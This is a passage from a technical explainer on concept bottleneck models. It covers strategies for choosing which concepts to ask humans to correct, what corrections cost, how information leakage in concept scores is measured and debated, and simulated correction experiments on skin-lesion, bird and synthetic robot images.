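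Uncertainty alone can waste her time. If the classifier had a fourth concept with a value of 0.5 and a weight of only 0.1, this rule would put it first, although either answer would change the melanoma probability by about one percentage point. A third rule therefore estimates how much an answer would change the output. If P is the current melanoma probability and pᵢ is the encoder's value for concept i, then

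expected change = pᵢ |P(cᵢ = 1) − P| + (1 − pᵢ) |P(cᵢ = 0) − P|

For streaks, an answer of "present" would raise the probability from 0.54 to 0.90, and "absent" would lower it to 0.41. The encoder gives these answers chances of 20% and 80%, so the expected change is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.08 for the veil and 0.06 for the network. Finding no veil would have the largest effect, lowering the probability to 0.16, but the encoder gives it a low chance.

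A fourth rule divides the expected change by the time or effort needed to get the answer. If the dermatologist needs three minutes with a magnifying instrument to check for streaks but only one minute for each of the other concepts, the veil now comes first.

| Rule | Streaks | Veil | Regular network | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0.5 (smallest first) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Streaks |
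| Expected change in probability | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.06 | Streaks |
| Expected change per minute | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | Veil |

Published rules differ from these in their details. Shin and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the example, the divergence is 0.09 for streaks, 0.03 for the veil and 0.02 for the network, which gives the same order. They also tested a rule that picks the concept expected to most reduce uncertainty about the final answer.

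Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine three quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = α × uncertainty + β × expected change − γ × cost

They tune α, β and γ on a small set of labelled examples. Because they subtract a penalty for time instead of dividing by time, someone has to choose the penalty per minute. With the expected changes above, a penalty of 0.01 per minute keeps streaks first (0.14 against 0.07), while a penalty of 0.05 puts the veil first (0.03 against 0.02).

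Their expected change also takes the average before the absolute value, so increases and decreases can cancel out. For streaks, the possible rise contributes +0.07 and the possible fall −0.10, which leaves only 0.03. If the output were a weighted sum with no logistic function, the two would cancel completely for every concept. The uncertainty term is therefore important in choosing which concept to ask about. On the bird photographs, each term alone beat a fixed order of questions, and the two combined beat either alone.

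All these rules depend on the encoder's own probabilities, so, like active learning, they tend to miss confident mistakes. Chauhan and colleagues reduce the problem by recalibrating the probabilities first, which corrects overconfidence on average but not in a particular photograph. Shin and colleagues also tried a rule that real users could never apply, starting with the concepts that the encoder had got most wrong. It did exceptionally well on every dataset, which suggests that better detection of confident mistakes would help.

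*Learning to Receive Help* points out that a large expected change isn't necessarily a change towards the right answer. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add the corrector's confidence to the rule, so a nurse who is unsure what a blue-white veil looks like would get fewer questions about veils.

### What a question costs

Shin and colleagues express the total cost of a prediction with n corrections as

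total = τ_g + N τ_f + n τ_i

where τ_g is the cost of running the encoder, τ_f the cost of running the predictor once, N the number of times it runs, and τ_i the cost of one human answer. Choosing by uncertainty needs a single run of the predictor. Expected change needs 2k + 2 runs for k concepts, because the software has to try both answers for each one. That is 8 runs for the skin classifier and 226 for the bird model.

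If a run takes a thousandth of a second, 226 runs take less than a quarter of a second. A person might need ten seconds to answer a question, so a rule that saves one question saves much more time than the computation takes. Shin and colleagues found that random choice became competitive only when human answers were very quick compared with running the model, which they consider unrealistic.

Human answers also vary in price. Chauhan and colleagues tested three cost models:

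- Every answer costs the same. They consider this reasonable for birds, since non-experts can identify most of the attributes.
- Each concept gets a random cost between 1 and 7, as a stress test.
- For chest X-rays, costs follow the expertise needed. After consulting specialists, the researchers set them at 1 for very easy concepts, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones.

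Almost anyone can see a fracture or a medical device on an X-ray, while some other findings need a radiologist. Under the third model, one difficult question uses as much of the budget as ten easy ones. With the same total budget, the version of the rule that accounted for this difference gave better accuracy than the version that ignored it.

### What simulated corrections achieved

In 2020, Koh and colleagues reported the first results from correcting concepts in CBMs. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped their jointly trained models less. They also helped less when a weighted sum replaced the three-layer X-ray predictor, although this change had made little difference in ordinary use.

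Chauhan and colleagues used a rule that chooses which concepts to ask about for each image. It outperformed both a random order and the best fixed order they could find on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives 5–10% over competitive baselines after five questions, while its results section gives 20–25% over any fixed order. A rival system that learned which questions to ask by trial and error was slightly better on knee X-rays after the first few questions, but did no better than random choice on chest X-rays.

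Shin and colleagues compared the rules on birds. To halve the error, they had to correct 43 concepts chosen at random but only 12 chosen by uncertainty. These concepts are individual yes-or-no values, though, and someone who reports a black wing has also answered whether the wing is blue, red or white. When the researchers corrected whole groups of related values, they had to correct 11 of the 28 groups when choosing at random and 7 when choosing by uncertainty. The group figures are closer to the number of questions a person would answer, and by that count choosing by uncertainty reduces the work by about a third instead of nearly three-quarters.

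They also found that setting one total number of corrections for a whole set of photographs worked better than allowing the same number for each, because the software could use more of them on difficult photographs. A clinic could do this if it reviews the day's lesions together, but not if it has to give each patient an answer immediately.

Even perfect corrections cannot supply information that the concept set lacks. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on the birds, but left about 29% of the answers wrong on SkinCon, the dataset of skin lesions with 48 concepts. Shin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data by hiding half of the relevant concepts from the model. An error of about 13% remained after they corrected all the others.

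In all of these experiments, software rather than a person made the corrections, by copying the concept labels from the dataset into the model. This simulates an expert who never tires, answers at once and always agrees with the dataset. The results show what a model can do with the recorded labels, and a real user with less time or certainty would probably achieve less.

The bird results especially overstate how much corrections help. Because the labels are majority-voted, a simulated correction supplies the species' usual attribute, whether or not the photograph shows it. Correcting all 112 concepts is like looking up the species in a table, which explains the error of zero. Shin and colleagues note that a user wouldn't have these majority-vote values.

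In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, a fixed order leads to questions about a bird's bill shape and wing colour, which are easy to see in the photograph. Their rule instead selects questions about the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which are closed. A birdwatcher who saw the bird fly past could reasonably be asked these questions, but someone with only the photograph would have to guess. The simulation does not reflect this difficulty, because it always supplies the answer.

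The chest X-ray task is also easier than it sounds. The model has to predict whether the X-ray is normal, and most of the 13 concepts are abnormal findings, so confirming one of these findings is nearly enough to classify the X-ray as abnormal.

### Making one correction do more

In the basic procedure, a correction changes the value of one concept in one case. But concepts are often related. Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, so someone who corrects the wing colour also provides evidence about the tail.

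*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) describes a way to fill in the concepts that nobody has checked. The method first measures how similar the concepts are, for example by how often they occur together in the training labels. It then sets each unchecked concept to the average value of the most similar concepts that a person has checked. If the two closest to "grey tail" are "grey wings" and "grey body", and the person has marked both as present, the tail value becomes 1. If only one is present, it becomes 0.5.

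With similarities from the training labels, this improved bird classification accuracy when between 20% and 80% of the concepts were known. The method had too little information below that range and little room for improvement above it. It also needs good similarities, since accuracy fell by up to 10% when Raman and colleagues took them from concept activation vectors or from an embedding model's vectors. Their method also discards the encoder's estimate for each concept it fills in, even if the relevant part of the bird, such as the tail, is clearly visible in the photograph.

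*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trains a network to update the remaining concept values after each correction. The network helped by itself, but it helped much more with a good rule for choosing which concepts to correct. It worked best when the developers trained it with the same rule they later used. A network trained on randomly chosen corrections works less well for users who always start with the most uncertain concept.

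Stochastic CBMs, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, build the relationships into the encoder. Instead of a separate estimate for each concept, the encoder produces a joint probability distribution over the logits, including how they vary together. When a person fixes one logit, standard formulas give the new expected value of another:

new z₂ = old z₂ + (covariance of z₁ and z₂ / variance of z₁) × (change in z₁)

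Suppose that veils and streaks tend to occur together in the skin classifier's training data, and that the ratio in brackets is 0.25. The dermatologist decides that the lesion with values (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) has no veil, and the software changes the veil's logit from 2.20 to −3. The logit for streaks then falls by 1.3, which lowers its value from 0.20 to 0.06. Setting the veil to 0 lowers the melanoma probability from 54% to 16%, and the update to streaks lowers it further, to 12%. The dermatologist did not check the streaks, so that update is only as reliable as the training data. If a patient's lesion has streaks but no veil, the update makes the diagnosis worse.

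Corrections can also carry over to later cases. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2024), Steinmann and colleagues add a memory to a CBM that stores each human correction together with the model's internal summary of the image. If a new image's summary is close enough to a stored one, the software can flag a likely mistake or reapply the correction. A dermatologist who has corrected the model once for mistaking a hair for a streak might not have to do it again for every hairy lesion, and the developers don't have to retrain the model.

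Whether reusing a correction works depends on why two photographs count as "close enough". Two photographs may have similar summaries because both show a hair, or because the same camera took them in the same light. In the second case, the software would apply the correction to lesions that don't need it. A strict threshold prevents most of these errors, but then the software seldom reuses a correction.

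### Letting users choose the concepts

So far, the user can change a concept's value but can't add or remove concepts. Setting a value to 0 doesn't remove the concept, because the predictor treats 0 as a finding that the concept is absent. If a hospital decided that the skin classifier shouldn't use veils and a user set the veil value to 0 for every lesion, the predictor would lower the melanoma score as if no veil were present.

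Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, solve this by giving the predictor a second list that records which concepts are in use. If c is the list of concept values and m is a list of ones and zeros, the predictor receives

(c₁m₁, c₂m₂, c₃m₃, m₁, m₂, m₃)

If a user removes the veil for the lesion in the example, the input becomes (0.2, 0, 0.1, 1, 0, 1). Because the fifth number is 0, the predictor can interpret the 0 for the veil as "not used" rather than "absent".

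During training, the software repeatedly picks a random number and then a random set of that many concepts, so the predictor learns to work with any selection. Users can then change the selection for each case without retraining. But the predictor has to learn a more complicated task. Barker and colleagues used a neural network with two inner layers of 100 units, so the user gets a shorter list of concepts but no simple weights for them.

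The software can also suggest a selection for each image. It starts with all the concepts and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the prediction most certain. On the birds, using six of the 28 concept groups gave an accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 75.3% using all 28. The procedure relies on the predictor's confidence, so it can favour concepts that support a confident wrong answer. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that it works well only if the predictor is well trained.

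In simulations, each correction also raised accuracy more with a short list of concepts than with the full list. Accuracy was lower with the short list at first, but became higher after a few corrections to each list. With fewer values to read, the user can also spot a wrong one more easily.

People don't necessarily choose useful concepts. When 30 online workers selected the concepts they thought relevant for identifying birds, the model was less accurate with their selections than with random selections of the same size. The workers often chose general attributes such as shape and rarely chose the colour of the nape, which some found hard to understand. Most were probably not bird experts, and experts might choose differently.

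Users may want to remove a concept for reasons other than accuracy. Barker and colleagues suggest that someone might want to exclude a person's sex from a prediction about a face. The software can drop that concept immediately, but other concepts, such as a beard, still carry much of the same information.

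## Whether concept scores mean what their names say

A model's value for "beard" can reveal more about people's sex than a correct record of their beards would. For example, if an encoder outputs 0.2 for clean-shaven men and 0.1 for women, the value reveals the sex of people who have no beard.

A concept explanation can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test. Developers can test correctness by comparing the concept values with people's judgements of new examples. They can test dependence by checking that the output changes with those values as the explanation shows. They also need to test whether each value tracks what people mean by the concept's name. For the skin classifier, the "veil" value should respond to a bluish film over the lesion, not to a ruler or a camera setting that often accompanies the film.

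An explanation can pass one test and fail another. A post-hoc CBM may detect veils correctly without explaining the hospital's original classifier. Concept vectors from different probe sets may detect veils equally well but point in different directions. A strict CBM passes the dependence test by design if the user sees the exact values and weights, so most doubts about CBMs are about whether the concept scores mean what their names say.

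### A correct value with extra information

Suppose a jointly trained skin classifier processes 100 lesions, half of them melanomas. Of these, 40 melanomas and 10 harmless lesions have veils. The encoder gives the veiled melanomas a veil score of 0.9, the veiled harmless lesions 0.6, and the other 50 lesions 0.1. If any score above 0.5 counts as "present", the encoder correctly identifies which lesions have veils.

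But among the veiled lesions, the value also contains extra information about the diagnosis, which is called leakage. A predictor with a starting value of −15 and a weight of 20 on the veil turns 0.9 into a score of 3, or a 95% chance of melanoma, and 0.6 into a score of −3, or a 5% chance. A dermatologist sees "veil present" in both cases and would probably attribute the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 to the encoder's confidence.

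Joint training favors this when λ, the weight on concept errors, is low. With that predictor, lowering the value for a veiled harmless lesion from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the total loss if λ is below about 7.

An incomplete concept set makes leakage more useful to the model, because the missing information can reach the predictor only through the values of other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the encoder may learn to store signs of spread in the grade value. If a clinician then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

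Leakage can also occur in sequential training, where the encoder is not trained on the task loss. If veils on harmless lesions tend to be fainter, the encoder will give them lower veil scores, and a predictor trained on those scores can use the difference.

Researchers noticed the problem soon after Koh and colleagues introduced CBMs. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). According to Sinha and Zhang, that study found significant leakage under joint training even after correlations between the concepts were explicitly removed. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, from the same year, compared the three training regimes. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), its results favoured independent training because the other two regimes tended to encode extra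 information from the input.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi and colleagues proposed two remedies for leakage: a side channel and an encoder that predicts concepts in sequence, using earlier ones to help predict later ones. Galliamov and colleagues object that the side channel makes a model less responsive to corrections and that predicting concepts in sequence makes them harder to separate.

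### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I(a, b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The initial uncertainty about b is its entropy, H(b). Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares the encoder's value ĉᵢ for a concept with the human label cᵢ:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

In the example, half of the lesions are melanomas, so H(y) is 1 bit. The true veil label leaves an 80:20 split between the two diagnoses, whether the veil is present or absent. This reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the label provides 0.28 bits. The encoder's values determine the diagnosis for all 50 veiled lesions and leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty for each of the others, so they provide 0.64 bits on average. The CTL score is the difference, 0.36.

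The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

If veils and streaks often occur together in real lesions, the second term accounts for that, so only the excess counts as leakage. The researchers average each score over the concepts to get a figure for the whole model.

Two CBMs trained on drawings of 3D shapes show why concept accuracy can't replace these scores. Both predicted the concepts and final classes perfectly, but one was trained with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. When Parisini and colleagues replaced every concept value with the true one, the first model stayed as accurate as its concepts allowed, while the second fell 67 percentage points short of that level. The CTL and ICL scores distinguished the two models without this test.

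Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the size of this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest on a skin-lesion dataset, where CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. ICL usually correlated less strongly with the shortfall, which suggests that leakage about the task does more harm than leakage between concepts.

Parisini and colleagues also identified several conditions that increase leakage:

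- **Little weight on concept errors.** Leakage fell as λ rose, but never to zero. At very high values, training sometimes failed on the task, or leakage increased again.
- **Concept values with too much room.** Logits leaked more than probabilities, even with the best λ for each.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. At low λ, the models were about as accurate as those with complete sets, so their accuracy gave no sign that anything was missing.
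- **A predictor that is too simple.** When the true rule was nonlinear but the predictor was a weighted sum, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons.

Developers choose weighted sums to make explanations readable, but such simple predictors can make the concept scores misleading. If streaks indicate melanoma only when a veil is also present, a weighted sum can't express the rule. Joint training can compensate by lowering the streaks score in lesions without a veil. The user can still read the weights, but the score understates the streaks in those lesions.

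Independent training combined with rounding avoids the leakage in the example, since 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1. Parisini and colleagues call such models "hard" CBMs and found that the models' CTL and ICL scores were close to zero on every dataset. But hard CBMs are less accurate. In Galliamov and colleagues' bird experiments, a hard, independently trained CBM identified the species correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a jointly trained CBM that used probabilities.

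Concept embedding models have more room for leakage because they represent each concept as a vector. Parisini and colleagues found that these models' task accuracy depended on how much information the vectors carried about the task, not on how accurate the concepts were. Giving concept errors more weight increased the information each vector carried about other concepts, the opposite of what happened in plain CBMs. On two of the five datasets, the vector for the true concept label also carried more information about the task than the vector for the opposite label, which could inflate the benefit of correcting concepts.

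Parisini and colleagues advise developers to test the concept labels before training an image network. For the skin classifier, developers would first train a weighted sum to predict the biopsy results from the dermatologists' concept labels, without photographs. If it does badly but a more flexible predictor does well, the weighted sum is too simple. If no predictor does well, the concept set is incomplete, and a higher λ won't generally prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that developers who can't get more concepts should conclude that the dataset doesn't suit a concept-based approach. Otherwise, they recommend choosing concept values no more expressive than the labels and setting λ where the leakage scores are lowest.

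### Penalising information from the input

Galliamov and colleagues add a penalty to training instead. Their method uses the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping what is useful for a prediction and discarding the rest. If X is the image, Z the network's internal summary of it, C the concept values and Y the task label, training tries to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

In practice, the first two terms become the usual concept and task losses. The third, weighted by β = 0.5, penalises concept values for carrying information about the image. The researchers tested two ways of approximating this objective, and the table shows results on the birds for the one that estimates I(X; C) directly.

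| Model | Species accuracy, before → after | Leakage, all concepts | Leakage, most predictive half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM with probabilities | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.69 → 2.00 | 16.29 → 13.23 |
| Independent CBM with rounded values | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.77 → 3.69 | 14.27 → 14.00 |
| Intervention-aware embedding model | 75.9% → 77.3% | 8.74 → 6.07 | 20.85 → 18.04 |

All three remained far below an ordinary network's 91.9%. On aPY, a more varied collection of images, the joint CBM improved from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the ordinary network's 86.6%. On an animal dataset, accuracy changed little and sometimes fell, although the paper's conclusion describes the gains as uniform.

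The leakage figures are harder to interpret. They are oracle impurity scores, which researchers compute by training small networks to predict each true concept from the values of other concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that this score varies widely across repeated measurements, doesn't measure leakage about the task, and is well above zero even for hard CBMs. In the table, the independent CBM with rounded values scores 3.77 before the penalty, not far below the joint CBM's 4.69.

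The objective doesn't clearly discourage the leakage in the 100-lesion example either. Scoring veiled melanomas 0.9 and veiled harmless lesions 0.6, instead of giving them the same score, adds 0.36 bits to both I(C; Y) and I(X; C). With β at 0.5, the reward is twice the penalty. The method can remove image details that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but only the concept loss discourages leakage that helps with the diagnosis.

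Galliamov and colleagues' own measurements further complicate their explanation, because in some cases the plain CBMs retained less information about the image than the versions with the penalty did. They suggest that plain CBMs discard useful information along with irrelevant information. The method may well improve accuracy, but the evidence that it makes concept values purer is weak.

### The case for keeping some leakage

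Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He also led the work on concept embedding models, which depend on leakage.

He first argues that concept sets in real applications are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Machine-made concept sets don't solve this, since the models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Parisini and colleagues accept that incomplete sets are a problem but conclude instead that some tasks don't suit concept-based models.

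A model without leakage must therefore lose accuracy when important concepts are missing. In Espinosa Zarlenga's example, which uses only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained CBM identified the correct species 47.6% of the time, while a hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled units did so 73.3% of the time. The missing concepts probably don't explain the whole gap, because a more flexible predictor in Parisini and colleagues' experiments reached 83.6% from the true values of 22 bird concepts, though possibly not the same 22. Encoder errors and the simpler predictor may explain much of the independent CBM's poor result.

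He then argues that leakage need not interfere with corrections. He divides each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ, and calls leakage "benign" if two conditions hold:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The first condition means that the remainders together contain whatever the image reveals about the task beyond the concepts. The second means that the correctable part contributes as much as the true concept would, given the other concepts (the subscript −i means "all except i"). The values 0.6 and 0.9 don't meet these conditions, because a single number encodes both the veil and the extra information, and correcting it to 1 erases the extra information. A hybrid model can meet them because it keeps the extra information in separate units.

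To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a task loss computed after replacing all the concept values with their labels:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

This trains the predictor to use correct concept values together with whatever else the representation contains. It directly encourages the first condition, but he only hypothesises that training will tend to satisfy the second, because that is the simpler solution. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with this loss and no concept loss, and the units he had assigned to the 22 concepts came to match them with an average area under the ROC curve of 81%. With a strong weight on the new loss, several leaky models that had barely responded to corrections began to respond well.

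In a paper that first appeared in 2025, Parisini and colleagues objected to treating good performance after corrections as evidence of interpretability. They found that poor performance after corrections reliably indicates leakage in a CBM, but good performance doesn't rule it out. Espinosa Zarlenga makes the narrower claim that a leaky model can still be correctable, and his experiments support that.

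He also disputes the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable, because critics rarely define interpretability in a testable way. His hybrid scored 93.7% for concept detection, against 93.9% for the independent CBM. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the additional loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM.

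These results show that the hybrid weights the named concepts much as the independent CBM does, but not how much the 500 unlabelled units contribute in total, because many small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid was 26 percentage points more accurate, and the unlabelled units were its main additional source of information, so a list of its top five concepts would leave out much of what produced the answer.

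Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. This reply confuses explaining a model's output with explaining the condition it predicts. A strict skin classifier with three concepts can't explain everything that makes a lesion a melanoma, but its concept values and weights fully explain its own output, including its mistakes. The hybrid is more accurate, but its concepts explain less of each prediction.

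He sets aside the safety concerns, which he considers legitimate but not specific to concept-based models. One concern is that leaked information may come from accidental patterns that don't hold at another hospital. Ordinary networks have this weakness too, but they don't come with a list of concepts that appears to rule it out.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts well-controlled leakage of task information when the concept set is incomplete, but considers leakage between concepts "always undesirable". Under this view, the skin classifier could have a visible, separate channel for border information, but its veil value should not also record streaks.

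### What human labels guarantee

Human labels tie each concept value to a name and let developers check it. If the encoder's output matches dermatologists' labels on 95% of new photographs, a user can expect similar accuracy on photographs of the same kind. But the labels don't determine what other information the value contains or which part of the image the encoder uses.

An encoder can therefore have no leakage and still predict a concept from the wrong evidence. For example, a bird encoder could recognise the species from other clues and then output that species' standard list of attributes. It would score perfectly on the majority-voted concept labels and zero on both CTL and ICL.

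*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used heat maps to examine concept predictions and found that the maps also highlighted irrelevant areas such as the background. Heat maps can be unreliable, so hiding part of the image is a more direct test. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment by Raman and colleagues in which CBMs still output values for concepts whose part of the image was completely covered. Such a guess is sometimes reasonable, as when grey wings suggest a grey tail, but a user who reads "grey tail" as an observation has misunderstood the explanation.

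Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, propose an encoder whose evidence people can inspect. It first cuts out the relevant parts of an image and masks the rest. It then compares each part with a set of learned example images, called prototypes, and gives the part the concepts of the prototypes it most resembles. The probability of choosing prototype j is

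q(j) = exp(sim(z, eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, eₖ))

where z is a vector for the image part and eⱼ is the vector for the prototype. Suppose a patch of skin has a similarity of 2 to a picture of a bluish film and 0 to a picture of a hair. The probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the two prototypes have veil probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the patch gets 0.84. The encoder rounds this to "present" before passing it to the predictor, which limits leakage.

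Users can check a table of prototypes and their concepts. If a ruler appears with the label "veil", they can relabel or delete that prototype, which changes the model's behaviour on every later image. They can also add new prototypes. To keep the pictures informative, training replaces each prototype with a real image part about halfway through. The model calculates the prototype's vector from that picture alone, so the vector can't contain anything the picture lacks.

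Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of leading CBMs. Their method still needs concept labels and a program that can find the relevant image parts. The masking guarantees that the hidden areas don't affect the prediction made from a part. However, a neural network calculates the similarities. A dermatologist can therefore see that the model matched a patch to a picture of a veil, but not whether the match was based on the film, the lighting or the colour of the surrounding skin.

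## When corrections improve predictions and when they make them worse

A dermatologist can overrule a model's match between a patch of skin and a veil even if she can't tell why the model made it. Whether her correction improves the diagnosis depends on how the model has learned to use the value she replaces. This is hard to study with real photographs because nobody knows the exact rule that links a lesion's features to the disease, so Skirzyński and colleagues tested corrections on their pictures of fictional robots, for which they had written the rule.

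### Robots with a known rule

Each robot is one of two types, a Glorp or a Drent. The rule gives every robot a score based on its body parts, counting each feature as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not:

score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

The probability that the robot is a Glorp is 1 / (1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other features scores 1.5, so it is almost certainly a Glorp. Adding knees lowers the score to −1.5, which makes the robot almost certainly a Drent. A model given every feature would be right 99% of the time.

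The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, and the models' encoders could detect knees in them no better than chance. The models trained on 3,800 robots whose feet came in six of the ten possible shapes. The 10,000 test robots had all ten shapes in equal numbers.

The researchers compared five concept sets. The first had the seven true concepts, which are all the features in the rule except elbows. The second had the 12 concepts that an annotator might list after looking at the training robots, with each of the six foot shapes as a separate concept. The third had the same 12 concepts, but CLIP labelled them. A language model wrote the fourth, and the fifth consisted of single words that CLIP had ranked.

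They also used three correctors. The perfect corrector always gave the true value, and a simulated expert was right 80% of the time on each concept. The third was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which looked at a larger picture of the robot. The software requested corrections for a robot only when they had more than a 20% chance of changing its predicted type. The table shows the plain CBM's accuracy before corrections and after each corrector had checked every concept for those robots.

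| Concept set | Before | Perfect corrector | 80% expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Listed from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

An ordinary network scored 88%, so the CBM beat it only with the true concepts and a perfect corrector. With CLIP's labels, perfect corrections reduced the CBM's accuracy to little better than the 50% expected from guessing, as half of the robots are Glorps.

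### A missing concept can't be corrected

When the concepts were listed from a sample, perfect corrections added eight percentage points but still left the CBM about two points behind the ordinary network. The remaining gap came from four shapes of foot that nobody had seen in training. For the 40% of test robots with one of these shapes, all six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent".

Two robots can both have a closed mouth and a round body and differ only in their feet, which are pointy on one and flat on the other, both in unseen shapes. Their true scores are 3.5 and −4.5, so one is a Glorp and the other a Drent. But their corrected concept lists are identical, so the predictor has to give both the same answer. After all corrections, the CBM classified 77% of the robots with unseen feet correctly, and 92% of the others. With the true concepts, which record whether feet are pointy,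 the figures were 91% and 93%.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three architectures that let image information reach the predictor outside the listed concept values. These could in principle have detected the missing foot shape, but none outperformed the ordinary network after perfect corrections. The researchers could find out why because they knew that foot shape was missing.

The concept embedding model's vectors contained enough information to tell whether unfamiliar robot feet were pointy or flat, but the model's predictor couldn't use it. A simple classifier trained on the vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet could tell the two apart 99% of the time. The same kind of classifier, trained instead on robots with familiar feet, was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones in four runs. The vectors thus recorded unfamiliar feet differently from familiar ones, and the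 model's predictor had learned only from the familiar ones.

The probabilistic CBM represents each concept by a range of possible vectors. A correction replaces that range with one of two fixed vectors, for "present" or "absent", which were trained to match the encoder's output. Since the encoder couldn't recognise knees, the two vectors for knees were nearly identical, and correcting the concept gave the predictor almost no information.

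The energy-based CBM learns concepts and task together from one summary of the image. Its accuracy before corrections rose by eight points when the researchers stopped training it on the concepts, which suggests that training on an incomplete list of concepts had made the summary less useful.

### Feeding a model its own answers

A missing concept limits how much corrections can help, but it doesn't explain why they made predictions worse with machine-made labels. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's predicted concept values to "present" or "absent" and entered the results as if a person had supplied them. This didn't change any answer about whether a concept was present, so a model that used only those answers should have kept its accuracy.

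Accurate corrections can make a leaky classifier's predictions worse. The leaky classifier for 100 lesions was right about 90 of them. It separated 40 veiled melanomas from 10 veiled harmless lesions by giving them veil values of 0.9 and 0.6. If someone confirms "veil present" for all 50 veiled lesions, every value becomes 1 and the predictor classifies them all as melanomas. Accuracy drops to 80%, even though the person made no mistake.

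The robot models behaved similarly. The next table gives the average change in the CBM's accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received corrections.

| Concept set | Own rounded answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Listed from a sample | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Same list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

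The researchers conclude that the models trained on automated concepts relied on leakage, which any correction removes. With CLIP's labels, true values harmed predictions even more than the model's own answers did. This makes sense if CLIP's "round head" scores were only weakly related to whether the head was round, because a predictor trained on those scores would not have learned to use the true value.

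The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the CBMs in the last three rows are label-free CBMs, whose predictors receive continuous scores. A correction sets a score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, so correcting every concept can produce a combination of extreme scores that never occurred in training. Some of the loss may come from these unfamiliar combinations rather than from lost information. Second, the standard CBM in the first two rows appears to round its concept values, so its zeros are unsurprising.

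The embedding model is a fairer test because its design was the same throughout. When trained on the true concepts, it lost 16.4 points on the corrected robots when given its own answers but gained 18.0 when given true values. When trained on CLIP's labels, it lost 3.6 points with its own answers and 1.0 with true values. Leakage alone therefore doesn't make corrections harmful. Corrections help if the true values add more than the correction erases, which happened only when the training labels were accurate.

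### Two correctors with the same accuracy

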